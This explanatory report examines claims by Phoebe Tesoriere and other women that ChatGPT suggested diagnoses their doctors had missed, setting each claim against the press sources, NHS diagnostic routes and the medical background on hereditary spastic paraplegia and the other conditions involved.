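# British women who say ChatGPT helped identify illnesses their doctors had missed

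## What was reported, and how a diagnosis is normally reached

In 2026 British news outlets ran stories about women who say that ChatGPT pointed them to a physical illness after doctors had attributed their symptoms to anxiety. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best documented of the women is Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old former teacher from Cardiff. She says the chatbot suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP), a group of rare genetic disorders that cause progressive stiffness and weakness, mainly in the legs. A genetic test confirmed the diagnosis in August 2025. Poppy Guy, whom the press named in July 2026, gives a similar account.

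Each of these stories includes the claim that the woman has the illness, which a test can settle, and the claim that she was diagnosed because of the chatbot. The second claim is much harder to check because nobody knows what her doctors would have found a month or a year later without the chatbot.

### The coverage, January to July 2026

Tesoriere's story appeared in the British press three months before the July coverage. Slavin (2026) reported it on the news and entertainment site LADbible on 7 April, in *Teacher, 23, who thought she had anxiety is hospitalised*. Thomas (2026) covered it a day later on the women's site Tyla, in *Woman, 23, hospitalised after putting symptoms into ChatGPT*. The Irish site Her.ie also ran the story, as *Woman, 23, given rare diagnosis after putting symptoms into ChatGPT*. By 10 April, the OECD had added it to an international database of AI incidents as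 *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026), classifying it as a case in which a chatbot relieved a harm caused by doctors' errors.

These four sources are closer to one, and none adds a second witness. LADbible and Tyla belong to the same publisher, and both credit their pictures to SWNS, a British news agency. Her.ie prints the same quotes from Tesoriere as LADbible. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries) labels its summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The only other party Slavin quotes, Cardiff and Vale University Health Board, neither confirmed nor disputed Tesoriere's account. It said it was sorry to hear about her experience and that it would be inappropriate to comment on an individual case.

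The LADbible and Tyla headlines also get the order of events wrong, placing Tesoriere's hospital stay after her use of ChatGPT and suggesting that the chatbot sent her there. In the body of Slavin's article, she has a seizure in 2025, spends 48 hours in a coma and is discharged before she turns to the chatbot. The interval before the test result is also unclear. Slavin writes that the diagnosis came months after the chatbot's suggestion, but Tesoriere, in the same article, describes a "matter of weeks" between hearing that it was anxiety and hearing that it was HSP. Those accounts are hard to reconcile if she turned to ChatGPT because of the anxiety label.

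Guy's name was the second to be reported, in July. Such stories were already familiar by then. In January, Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) said that anecdotes of lifesaving chatbot advice were appearing online more and more often. In March, The Times' *ChatGPT listened when my GP didn’t* (2026) described Katie, a 28-year-old teacher who had been in pain since her daughter's birth in 2023. Her doctor told her that this is just what happens after children. ChatGPT put her at ease with a sympathetic sentence and a list of possible causes, but no diagnosis.

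*Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026), New York Times reporting reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, draws on more people. Hundreds answered a request to describe how they used AI for their health, and reporters interviewed dozens. The women in the article knew that chatbots often got things wrong, and some had run into serious errors. Most would have preferred a doctor but felt they couldn't rely on one. People who answer such a request tend to have a story to tell, so the interviews are better evidence of why patients try a chatbot than of how often it works.

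### From the GP to a confirmed diagnosis

For most people in Britain, a diagnosis starts with a GP, or general practitioner, the family doctor who treats common complaints and decides who needs a specialist. Appointments are free and typically last about ten minutes. The GP asks about the symptoms and the patient's history, examines whatever seems relevant, and may order blood tests. The GP often then waits, because most aches and dizzy spells go away by themselves, and if one hasn't after a few weeks, that is useful evidence for a diagnosis.

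If the GP suspects something that needs a specialist, they send a referral letter to a hospital. A consultant (a senior specialist) reads it and either decides how soon to see the patient or sends it back with advice. The specialist examines the patient in more detail and can order tests that a GP usually can't, such as nerve studies and genetic tests. The National Health Service (NHS) in England aims for 92% of patients to start treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Wales, where Tesoriere lives, aims for 95% within 26 weeks. Neither has met its target for years. The NHS also stops counting the wait when a specialist discharges someone without treatment, so a patient who leaves hospital with no explanation is no longer counted as waiting and has to start again with the GP.

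Patients can also go to A&E (accident and emergency), a hospital's emergency department, without a referral. A nurse first triages them, deciding how urgently they need care and where. Doctors then look for anything that could soon kill or seriously disable them, and if they find nothing like that, they usually send the patient home with a letter to the GP. This is a sensible way to run an emergency department, but it works poorly for finding an illness that develops over years. Tesoriere's account involves both routes. The seizure took her into hospital, and Her.ie reported that she later took the chatbot's suggestion to her GP and then had the genetic test.

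Throughout this process, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, ordered by how likely or how dangerous each is. A condition's likelihood depends partly on how well it fits the symptoms and partly on its base rate, which is how common it is among people like the patient, whatever their symptoms. The base rate affects this likelihood more than most people expect.

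In an invented example, a city of a million has 20 people with a rare disease, 18 of whom have weak legs. A common condition affects 50,000 people, and only one in twenty of them has weak legs, but that is still 2,500 people. If a person with weak legs has one of these two conditions, the chance that it is the rare disease is 18 in 2,518, or less than 1%, even though weak legs are far more typical of the rare disease. The doctor then taps the patient's knee and finds unusually brisk reflexes. Suppose 80% of the 18 have brisk reflexes, but only 1% of the 2,500 do. That leaves about 14 people with the rare disease and 25 with the common condition, so the chance of the rare disease rises from under 1% to more than a third.

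A GP who considers the common explanation first is therefore reasoning well, on average. Problems arise when nobody reconsiders the other possible diagnoses after the treatment fails or a new sign appears.

A diagnosis is confirmed when an examination or a test establishes it. Until then it is a suggestion, even if it comes from a consultant. For a genetic disorder, the confirmation comes from a DNA test, but a laboratory doesn't look for every disorder at once. A doctor has to request a test for a particular disorder or group of disorders and have a reason for the request, which means somebody must think of the disease first. A suggestion from a relative, a search engine or a chatbot can matter at this point.

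### What a chatbot does with a list of symptoms

A chatbot can help write the list of possible diagnoses, but it can't do the tests. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely and useful continuations of whatever a user types. Weinstock (2026), in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, quotes Catherine Shuster Bruce, a doctor and editor at the medical publisher BMJ Group, who explains that the model predicts the next token, a fragment of a word, based on probability. Much medical writing names diseases alongside the symptoms they cause, so a typed list of symptoms tends to bring up the conditions associated with them in that writing. The result reads like a differential diagnosis and may be a good one, but it may also include what Shuster Bruce calls "plausible-sounding, false information", in the same confident tone as the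 rest.

A search engine returns a list of websites, while a chatbot writes a detailed explanation based on the symptoms, history and test results a person supplies, according to InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), an explainer for Australian doctors. That makes the answer feel like a consultation, but it also makes it depend heavily on what the person thought to supply. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford University, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not have realised were worth mentioning.

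The chatbot also cannot test reflexes. Tesoriere's list, as Slavin gives it, included reflexes that swung between overactive and absent. People usually learn this when a clinician tests them, so part of what she typed in probably came from earlier examinations by the doctors who had missed the disease.

Weinstock, who writes a wellness column for the American magazine *W*, gives an example of how the list of possible diagnoses changes with new information. A blood test had shown her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, at about 204 micrograms per litre, where anything above 150 counts as high. Her vitamin B12 was more than double the normal level. She gave ChatGPT only these two results and asked what was wrong. It listed liver disease, chronic inflammation, certain blood disorders and, less commonly, some cancers. It then asked for her age and sex, and whether she was taking supplements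 or having injections. She was taking many supplements and had had an intravenous vitamin drip two weeks earlier. The drip then became the likely explanation for the B12, and the ferritin was only slightly raised, probably from mild inflammation.

Nothing in her blood had changed between the two answers. The follow-up questions were the right ones, and a doctor would have asked them too, preferably before mentioning cancer. The second explanation is far more reassuring than the first and probably better, but it is still a suggestion. Further conversation could not confirm it, but a repeat blood test some weeks after the drip could.

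### How many people ask

According to OpenAI figures from January 2026, cited by Weinstock, 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and their questions make up more than 5% of all messages. *AI-informed patients* (Tan, 2026), a doctor's opinion piece for the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, gives a weekly figure of around 230 million people. The two figures are reasonably consistent. Forty million a day adds up to 280 million over a week, so the average person would be asking on little more than one day a week. Both figures are worldwide and cover all health questions, from fibre to a possible stroke, so they don't show how many people want a diagnosis.

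With 40 million people consulting ChatGPT every day, something that happens to one in a million of them happens 40 times a day. Newspapers could therefore publish many true stories of rescue, like the women's, or of disaster, however well or badly the chatbot performs on average.

British numbers come mostly from surveys. The Times wrote that Katie "is now in the majority", based on a survey of 1,000 UK women aged 20 to 50 in which 53% said they would use a free AI tool for medical advice, even while acknowledging a 20% error rate. That figure measures willingness to use such a tool rather than actual use. Intimina, a Swedish company that makes women's health products, ran the survey. It also found that 66% of the women had avoided booking a GP appointment or collecting a prescription because of the associated costs. Seeing a GP is free in the UK, so this result is odd unless the costs are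 things like prescription charges, bus fares and unpaid time off work.

A survey that asked about actual behaviour found a much smaller figure. *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms*, from the cancer charity The Eve Appeal, reports a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 women, in which 9% of those with gynaecological problems had asked AI about them. The two surveys covered different groups, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but 9% is the safer guide to what British women with symptoms were doing.

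People who already use AI for health report mixed results. In *AXA RESEARCH SHOWS AI IS DRIVING PEOPLE TO DELAY CARE*, a 2026 survey by the private health insurer AXA Health, 78% of these users said AI had helped them understand medical terms, test results or treatment plans. However, 37% said checking symptoms with it had made them more anxious, a quarter had received information that later turned out to be incorrect or misleading, and 59% said one question always or often led to more. AXA Health sells access to doctors, so it has an interest in publicising problems with AI, though the 78% figure does little to support that interest.

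AI companies have built products for this demand. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in early January 2026, and Anthropic followed within days with Claude for Healthcare. Both can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data. Microsoft's Copilot Health came out the same year. According to *ChatGPT Health risk or innovation*, from the Australian GPs' college RACGP, OpenAI describes its product as designed to "support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis. ThePrint's *Women are asking ChatGPT for health advice* (2026) reports that researchers who tested ChatGPT Health found it accepted delay in more than half of the scenarios where doctors would have recommended emergency care. Tesoriere typed her symptoms into the ordinary chatbot, not one of these products, and her genetic result came five months before the first of them launched.

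The British government plans to add an AI-enabled "GP in your pocket" to the NHS app by 2028 for non-urgent enquiries, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. Pulse also cites an analysis by the Health Foundation, a charity, suggesting that patients may resist the tool.

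## Phoebe Tesoriere and hereditary spastic paraplegia

The LADbible, Tyla and Her.ie articles about Tesoriere are based on copy from the SWNS agency. Most of the other coverage is based on Danielle Herbert's report for BBC Wales, which mHealthSpot's *Woman diagnosed with rare condition using ChatGPT* retells. The Asia Business Daily's *"Doctors Didn't Know"... US Woman in Her 20s Diagnoses Paralysis With ChatGPT* credits People magazine and matches mHealthSpot on most details, though its headline wrongly places her in the US. Nearly everything in both the SWNS and BBC lines of reporting comes from Tesoriere herself.

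### From a childhood limp to a coma

As a child, Tesoriere limped and had trouble keeping her balance. Her left hip socket was missing, and surgeons restored it with bone grafts. She also had hypermobility (unusually flexible joints), which led to physiotherapy and tests for conditions such as dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination. Because a bad hip can explain a child's limp, there was little reason to look for another cause.

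At about 19, Tesoriere collapsed at work with a seizure. mHealthSpot reports that doctors blamed anxiety, which went into her medical records, and that she was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2022. Her.ie instead reports that doctors diagnosed epilepsy in February 2022, after the collapse, and that anxiety came up later, when she went into hospital with suspected appendicitis and couldn't feel her legs. An MRI scan was clear, and she says she was told she had "probably just got anxiety".

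Whether doctors suggested anxiety before or after the scan matters for judging them. Tesoriere says her first seizure was put down to anxiety. Doing that in a teenager with no psychiatric history is a worse mistake than suggesting anxiety after a scan has found nothing. But the scan couldn't have ruled out HSP, because a routine MRI can look normal in people who have it. The Asia Business Daily also lists depression among the labels she was given, but the other two accounts don't mention it.

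In December 2024, when she was struggling to walk, doctors told her she had Todd's paralysis. The press describes this as legs that go stiff after seizures, but doctors normally use the term for temporary weakness after a seizure, usually on one side of the body, which clears within a day or two. It is a sensible initial diagnosis for a patient diagnosed with epilepsy who suddenly can't move properly, but it doesn't explain a limp that began in childhood.

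The next month she had a seizure at home, fell down the stairs and couldn't walk at all. The hospital presumed she had injured her spinal cord. According to Her.ie, doctors later attributed the abnormalities they had seen to HSP. Her sister, Yasmin Tesoriere, writes on the fundraising page *I'm raising £5000 to provide my sister with the wheelchair* that Phoebe had lost feeling in her limbs and spent three months in hospital. After two months of physiotherapy she could walk again, which people around her called "a miracle".

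In June 2025 Tesoriere's hair came out in clumps and she shaved off what was left. She says doctors blamed stress and then her epilepsy medication.

In July she had a seizure in her sleep, and her partner, Georgia, couldn't wake her. The agency reported that she was in a coma for 48 hours, while mHealthSpot and The Asia Business Daily say three days. She says that when she woke, a neurologist told her that she had neither a spinal cord injury nor epilepsy, and that anxiety and trauma were causing her condition. After her discharge, a doctor's letter said that if she came back to hospital, staff were to treat her as a mental health patient. LADbible, Tyla and Her.ie paraphrase the letter without quoting it, so it could have been a blanket instruction or a narrower note about follow-up care.

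### The query, the GP and the test

Tesoriere then typed her symptoms into ChatGPT. She listed the erratic reflexes, bladder and bowel incontinence, loss of feeling below the navel and the elbows, locked ankles, hair loss, epilepsy and an inability to walk. She included epilepsy even though, by her own account, a neurologist had just told her she didn't have it. This may well have helped, since epilepsy is a recognised feature of some forms of HSP.

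Accounts of ChatGPT's reply differ. Thomas writes that it "instantly" diagnosed HSP. mHealthSpot reports that it suggested several possible conditions, including HSP, and Her.ie says HSP came up "as an option". The version with several conditions is easier to believe because it appears in both lines of reporting, and no quotation from Tesoriere supports the single answer. It also fits better with her going back and forth with her partner afterwards about whether to see a doctor at all, thinking "surely it can't be that". None of the articles names the other conditions, so it is unclear how high HSP ranked among them or how good the other suggestions were.

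She decided that the worst a doctor could say was no. Her GP agreed that HSP was a "plausible reason" for her symptoms. Only mHealthSpot reports that the GP also ordered the genetic test. GPs usually have to go through a specialist for these tests, so "ordered" may mean that the GP referred her. In August 2025 the result confirmed what the articles call the complex quadriplegic type, which affects all four limbs.

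The July date for the coma helps narrow the disputed interval between her ChatGPT query and her diagnosis. If she used ChatGPT after leaving hospital in July and got her result in August, the interval was less than nine weeks. Her own "matter of weeks" would then be right, and Slavin's "months" would be at best an exaggeration. Even nine weeks is quick for a GP appointment, a sample, laboratory work and a result, so someone may have hurried the test, or one of the dates may be wrong.

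There is little outside confirmation of this account. Yasmin Tesoriere's page supports the diagnosis, the long hospital stay and the hair loss, but doesn't mention ChatGPT, the anxiety label or the coma. The health board has acknowledged that Phoebe Tesoriere was in its care and that getting a diagnosis was difficult. The conversation with the chatbot, the neurologist's remarks, the letter and the GP's reaction all rest on what she told reporters. So does the laboratory result, because the articles neither reproduce the report nor name the gene. There is no particular reason to doubt her, but the gene matters because it largely determines which of her symptoms HSP can explain.

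### What HSP does to the nerves

The brain controls the legs through the corticospinal tracts, bundles of nerve fibres that run from the surface of the brain into the spinal cord, where they connect with the nerves that work the muscles. Each fibre is an extension of a single cell, which has to transport supplies along the fibre's whole length. In HSP this transport fails. *Metabolite profile in hereditary spastic paraplegia analyzed using magnetic resonance spectroscopy* describes the result as a "dying back", in which the fibre decays from its far end towards the cell. The disease appears in the legs because the longest fibres are affected most, and those for the legs are the longest, at half a metre or more in an adult.

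Signals from the brain also restrain the spinal cord's reflexes, so as the fibres die, the legs become stiff as well as weak, and the knee jerks too briskly when tapped. Rubin (2025) adds in *Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia*, an entry in a medical manual, that two other sets of fibres degenerate to a lesser extent. One carries the sense of vibration and position to the brain, and the other carries information the brain uses for coordination. An urgent need to urinate is a common early sign.

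Doctors call the disease pure when it stays mostly within these limits, and complicated or complex when it brings other problems. NHS 111 Wales' *Spastic paraplegia, hereditary* puts about 90% of patients in the pure group. The complicated forms can include damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, epilepsy, poor balance, loss of sight or hearing, learning difficulties, dementia, and trouble with speech or swallowing. These forms are more common among patients at specialist clinics. In an Italian study, *Next Generation Molecular Diagnosis of Hereditary Spastic Paraplegias*, 65% of patients with an identified mutation had a complex form. People with more severe or puzzling symptoms are probably more likely to be included in such a study.

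Estimates of how common HSP is vary widely. *Metabolite profile in hereditary spastic paraplegia* gives 1 to 5 people per 100,000, while *Children with Genetically Confirmed Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia* gives 0.1 to 9.6. At 1 to 5 per 100,000, Wales, with a little over three million people, would have between 30 and 160 patients. If a tenth of them have a complicated form, that makes 3 to 16 people. A GP with 2,000 patients would most likely never meet one in their career.

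### Inheritance and the gene test

Each person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. One faulty copy is enough to cause the dominant forms of HSP, so these tend to run visibly in families. Recessive forms require two faulty copies. The parents usually have one each and are healthy, so the first sick child comes as a surprise. GeneReviews' *Uncomplicated (Pure) Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia Overview* attributes 75–80% of pure HSP to dominant inheritance. NHS 111 Wales says that people with complicated HSP have usually inherited a faulty gene from both parents.

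Family history is one of the main clues to HSP, but many patients have no known relatives with the disease. In the Italian study, 44% of the 70 patients with a confirmed mutation were apparently the only cases in their families. None of the articles mentions a relative of Tesoriere's with similar symptoms.

Without that clue, HSP looks like many other conditions. Doctors have to rule out multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy, pressure on the spinal cord, and shortages of vitamin B12 or copper. GeneReviews notes that several people presumed to have cerebral palsy turned out to have mutations in HSP genes. *Challenges and Controversies in the Genetic Diagnosis of Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia* (Saputra and Kumar, 2021) counts 81 genetic forms of the disease, 28 of which involve genes that medical databases also link to other disorders. It also lists inherited conditions that can resemble HSP but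 respond to treatment, such as dopa-responsive dystonia, a movement disorder that usually improves markedly with the drug levodopa. A patient who accepted a chatbot's suggestion of HSP without a test could miss a treatable illness.

Even specialists often misdiagnose HSP before the test results come back. *Clinical features and genetic spectrum of Chinese patients with hereditary spastic paraplegia* covers 95 people first diagnosed with HSP, of whom only 54 still had that diagnosis after long follow-up and genetic testing. Doctors had examined those patients before diagnosing them, so "plausible" was about as much as Tesoriere's GP could properly say.

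Doctors diagnose HSP mainly by examining the patient and ruling out other conditions, using scans of the brain and spine and sometimes an analysis of spinal fluid. They order genetic tests only in some cases. A laboratory can test a panel of genes already linked to the suspected disease, or it can sequence far more of the patient's DNA. GeneReviews notes that a panel requires the doctor to guess which genes are likely to be involved, whereas broader sequencing doesn't. This slightly weakens the case for the chatbot, because a doctor who suspected an inherited nerve disease, without thinking of HSP in particular, could have requested the broader test and found the same mutation.

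Tesoriere would have learned much less from a negative result than she did from the positive one, because she could have had HSP and still tested negative. The Italian laboratory found a disease-causing mutation in only 70 of 239 patients, because many of the genes behind the disease are still unknown and some of the patients presumably had another condition.

In *Clinical and Paraclinical Indicators of Motor System Impairment in Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia*, a small study, patients waited on average about 15 years between their first symptoms and their first visit to the clinic, and one waited 41. Tesoriere waited about three and a half years from her epilepsy diagnosis, or some two decades from the limp. Neither is unusual for this disease. The figures suggest that she could easily have waited much longer without ChatGPT, but they come from a mixed group of patients, most of whom, unlike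 her, presumably hadn't spent three months in hospital with suspected spinal cord damage.

### Seizures, hair loss and the rest of her symptoms

Tesoriere says that the diagnosis "explained everything", and it does explain much of her illness. The stiff ankles, bladder trouble and worsening walk are typical of HSP. A complicated form can cause both overactive and absent reflexes, because damage to the corticospinal tracts exaggerates reflexes and damage to the nerves in the limbs abolishes them. Damage to those nerves could also account for some of the numbness. The symptoms in her arms are more unusual. Rubin writes that HSP usually spares the arms and most sensation.

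Complicated HSP can include seizures. GeneReviews lists epilepsy or seizures among the possible effects of mutations in at least three of the genes, *NIPA1*, *KIF1A* and *ERLIN2*, though only rarely for *KIF1A*. HSP may not be the cause of Tesoriere's seizures, however. If it is, the doctors who diagnosed epilepsy in 2022 were correct but missed the underlying condition, and the neurologist who withdrew the diagnosis in 2025 was wrong. The articles are inconsistent on this point, listing epilepsy both among her misdiagnoses and among the symptoms that led ChatGPT to the answer. It is also possible that the neurologist was right about the seizures but wrong to extend the same explanation to her legs. A gene test can't determine whether he or she was right about the seizures. A recording of her brain's electrical activity during one could provide evidence, but the articles don't mention such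 a recording.

Phoebe's hair loss fits HSP least well. Neither NHS 111 Wales nor Rubin lists it as a feature of the disease, and Yasmin Tesoriere attributes it to everything her sister's body had been through, which is close to what the doctors said. It is also odd that Phoebe suddenly lost the ability to walk in January 2025 and recovered within months, because HSP normally progresses slowly. A fall, a seizure or a long stay in bed on top of a slow disease might produce this pattern. A doctor who saw only that episode would have had some reason to doubt a degenerative illness.

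### The claim about MRSA

Her.ie reports as confirmed that Tesoriere had MRSA, a bacterium resistant to several common antibiotics, when she was three days old, and that her gene then mutated and caused the disease. Thomas attributes the claim to doctors without naming any. Tesoriere herself claims much less in her quotes. She says it turns out she had MRSA as a baby, and that a specialist told her an MRI of her hip, taken when she was 15, showed signs of deteriorating nerves that doctors "would not have known to pick up".

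The claim is almost certainly wrong. People with HSP generally inherit the faulty gene, though some have a new mutation that neither parent has. *A p.Arg499His mutation in SPAST is associated with infantile-onset complicated spastic paraplegia* describes one such mutation in a Japanese patient who also had epilepsy and poor coordination. New mutations of this kind normally arise in the egg or sperm, or in the first few divisions of the embryo, so they end up in all or most of the body's cells. A three-day-old baby already has more than a trillion cells, and an infection at that age would have to make the same change to the same gene in nerve cells throughout the brain and spinal cord. Bacteria have no known way of doing that.

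GeneReviews lists some infections as alternative diagnoses to HSP. HIV, syphilis and a virus called HTLV-1 can damage the spinal cord and cause similar stiffness without any inherited fault. MRSA isn't on that list, but a bacterial infection in a newborn's hip can destroy the joint. MRSA might therefore have had something to do with the missing socket, and a remark about the hip could have turned into a claim about the gene. This is a guess, and none of the articles makes the connection.

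The mistake could matter to her family. If an infection had caused the mutation, her relatives would have no inherited risk to consider. If she has a recessive form, each full brother or sister had a one in four chance of inheriting the disease and a one in two chance of being a healthy carrier. Rubin recommends that patients see a genetic counsellor, who can work out relatives' risks once the gene is known.

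### Who contributed what

Tesoriere did most of the work by putting years of scattered findings into one list and taking the result to a GP soon after being told that her problem was anxiety. ChatGPT supplied the name of a disease that nobody treating her is reported to have raised. This was valuable but less mysterious than the headlines suggest, because the NHS page on HSP already lists weak, stiff legs, bladder problems and epilepsy together. Larger tests are needed to show how often chatbots can do the same for other rare genetic disorders.

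The GP agreed that hereditary spastic paraplegia was plausible, which led to the laboratory test that confirmed it. The GP could have looked no further than the anxiety entry in Tesoriere's records, as her account suggests others had done.

Cardiff and Vale University Health Board said it was sorry, recognised how difficult getting a diagnosis had been for Tesoriere and her family, and invited her to contact its Concerns Team. mHealthSpot calls this an apology. It is a limited one, because the board did not admit any specific error or mention the anxiety label or the letter.

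mHealthSpot also quotes Dr Rebeccah Tomlinson, a GP in Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan, who is not identified as Tesoriere's own doctor. "It's difficult for GPs to know everything," she said, and pressure on the NHS means they have to know even more. She regards AI tools as a useful starting point, provided the patient then talks to a professional. GPs for their part need to be "open and receptive" when someone brings in a chatbot's suggestion. By Tesoriere's account, her visit to the GP went much like this.

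Tesoriere says her doctors hope to slow the disease, but NHS 111 Wales says that nothing can prevent, slow or reverse it. Treatments for the symptoms include physiotherapy, splints, muscle relaxants and Botox injections for stiff muscles. She has physiotherapy once a week, wears splints on her arms at night and is looking into Botox. She uses a catheter six times a day and needs Georgia's help on the stairs. She had to give up teaching children with special educational needs, but runs a tutoring business and is studying for a master's degree in psychology. The wheelchair she bought in a hurry after leaving hospital doesn't fit her and strains her back, hips and shoulders. Her sister's appeal for a better one had raised £4,780 of its £5,000 target.

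## Poppy Guy and other patients with similar accounts

The July 2026 coverage also named Poppy Guy, but judging her account would require knowing her symptoms, what her doctors said, what the chatbot suggested and which test confirmed the diagnosis. Five other women who used ChatGPT have made most of these details public. Of the five, only Pippa Collins-Gould lives in Britain, and only Caroline Gamwell had been diagnosed with anxiety, as Tesoriere had.

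ChatGPT's role in these cases ranged from naming a disease that nobody had suggested to putting a hospital's report into plain English, though headlines tend to credit it with a diagnosis.

### Naming a condition

Gamwell, 31, is a physical therapist in Denver who specialises in the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder, womb and bowel. Her pain began in her teens, with spasms along her spine and through her torso and pelvis. According to the New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the first explanation she got, at 17, was anxiety. In college it was fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain with no visible cause. In graduate school it was chronic fatigue syndrome plus psychosomatic symptoms, and then fibromyalgia again. She had seen fibromyalgia in her own patients and didn't think she had it.

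In October 2025 she described her symptoms to ChatGPT in precise medical terms and asked for ten possible diagnoses. She disputed its answers over more than 12,000 words and rejected many of them. One she kept was pelvic congestion syndrome, in which veins in the pelvis widen and blood pools in them. A procedure confirmed the diagnosis. She had surgery in January 2026 and had no symptoms by spring.

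This is the strongest of the five cases because ChatGPT's suggestion led to a test and then to an operation that relieved some 14 years of pain. Some women have widened pelvic veins without pain, so the procedure wouldn't prove that the veins were causing hers. Her recovery is better evidence, though a few months is a short follow-up.

Asking for more possible diagnoses raises the chance that the list includes the right one, but it also adds wrong ones. If a single condition explained Gamwell's pain, nine of the ten suggestions were wrong. Such a list is useful only to someone who can rule out the wrong ones, and Gamwell herself wondered how many people would have realised that several of the suggestions made no sense.

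Patty Costello, a user experience researcher in Idaho, had bouts of nausea, diarrhoea, heartburn and fatigue for more than a decade. Several tests showed inflammation but didn't lead to a diagnosis. ChatGPT made nine suggestions, one of which was mast cell activation syndrome, in which immune cells set off allergic reactions with no clear trigger. An allergist agreed, and Costello estimates that medication has made her about 80% better. The Star doesn't mention a test that confirmed the syndrome, and doctors disagree about how strictly to define it. Costello said that everything she read about it seemed to match her symptoms, but that is weak evidence because a disease with a long enough list of symptoms will match those of many people.

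The case of Margie Smith, a 70-year-old in North Carolina, is harder still to check because no single test can confirm long COVID. She had seen an allergist, three lung specialists, an ear, nose and throat doctor and a cardiologist. With the help of a Facebook group and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, she concluded that she had long COVID and that it had caused dysautonomia, in which the body has trouble regulating functions such as pulse and blood pressure. Her symptoms are now manageable, and she credits both her doctors and Claude, but her improvement doesn't show whether the chatbot was right.

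Marly Garnreiter, a 27-year-old from Paris, ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT. She developed night sweats and itchy skin in early 2024, shortly after her father died of colon cancer, according to the health site Ask Dr. Nandi. She was also losing weight while eating normally. She attributed the symptoms to anxiety and grief herself. When she entered them into ChatGPT, it told her that she likely had blood cancer, Tyla (2025) reports. "We were all sceptical and told to only consult real doctors," she said.

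Around Christmas she had constant chest pain and was tired all the time. Her GP ran a scan in January 2025, which showed a mass on her left lung. A biopsy in February identified Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, and she started chemotherapy in March.

Night sweats, unexplained weight loss and itching are textbook symptoms of lymphoma, so lymphoma was a much easier suggestion to make than HSP. If Tyla paraphrased ChatGPT correctly, "likely" was still too strong. Hodgkin lymphoma affects roughly three people in 100,000 each year, and far more people sweat at night or lose weight after a death in the family. A better answer would have been that cancer was possible but something else was more probable, and that she should ask a doctor to check. She might have found that easier to act on. It's impossible to know whether a scan at that point would have shown the mass.

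### Prompting a test

In OpenAI's own account of Lauren Bannon's case, *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot never mentions cancer, though her story is often told as ChatGPT finding a cancer.

Bannon, who runs a marketing business in the US, noticed in February 2024 that her little fingers wouldn't bend in the morning and at night. She also had heart palpitations. An X-ray was normal. A specialist diagnosed seronegative rheumatoid arthritis (the form without the usual antibodies) and prescribed medication she was reluctant to take. In September she developed burning stomach pain so bad that she lived on toast and water. Doctors looked into her stomach with a camera, found inflammation and gave her acid-reducing drugs, which didn't stop the pain.

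Bannon had been entering her symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT at night, and she asked it what mimics rheumatoid arthritis. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, a gland in the neck. It also told her to ask her doctor for a test of her TPO antibodies, which are a sign of that attack. The doctor resisted at first because her other thyroid results were normal. Bannon insisted, and her level was about six times the normal one. The result led her to see a hormone specialist. A neck scan then revealed two lumps, and a biopsy showed that they were cancerous. Surgeons removed her thyroid, and she had radioactive iodine to kill any remaining cancer cells.

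Bannon's doctor had a reason to resist. More than one adult in ten has these antibodies, many of them never become ill, and a positive result seldom changes the treatment of someone whose thyroid hormones are normal. It is also unclear how much of her illness Hashimoto's explained. OpenAI doesn't report that her fingers or stomach got better after the thyroid treatment. ChatGPT gave her a reason to look at her neck, where there happened to be lumps.

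TRT Balkan's *How ChatGPT helped one woman uncover a hidden cancer* (2025) describes doctors as dismissing Bannon's symptoms. That is harsh on doctors who X-rayed her, named a recognised disease and offered treatment for it. They may well have picked the wrong disease, but Bannon didn't face the kind of refusal to look further that Tesoriere describes.

"Without it, the cancer would have spread," Bannon said. It might have, but many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they never cause trouble, and more scanning finds more of these slow-growing cancers. In South Korea, where ultrasound checks of healthy people became popular, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Bannon's cancer had an aggressive mutation, so she was more likely than most thyroid cancer patients to need the operation.

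### Urging someone to get care

Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, had not been misdiagnosed when she asked ChatGPT about red spots that had appeared all over her legs during a nap. In a video quoted by Michigan Public, she says the chatbot replied, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk." Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets, the cell fragments that make blood clot. Spots like hers are typically tiny bleeds under the skin. She says she may not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT hadn't been so insistent.

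ChatGPT could give this advice without identifying her disease, using only the standard first-aid knowledge that sudden unexplained spots can mean bleeding. British parents learn to press a glass against a child's rash and to get help urgently if it doesn't fade. A nurse on a telephone helpline would probably have told Crystal much the same, but she asked ChatGPT, which was at hand, and its advice was firm enough to get her out of the house.

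OpenAI tells a similar story about a 45-year-old man named Aten, who had been unwell for months when he coughed up reddish sputum over a holiday weekend. ChatGPT mentioned a blood clot in the lung and heart failure among the serious possibilities and told him to see a doctor right away. The first few tests were negative, but an ultrasound then showed that his heart was pumping out about 25% of the blood it held with each beat, less than half the healthy share. In this case the chatbot both named the condition and urged him to act, though his wife, a nurse, had already told him to take the symptom seriously.

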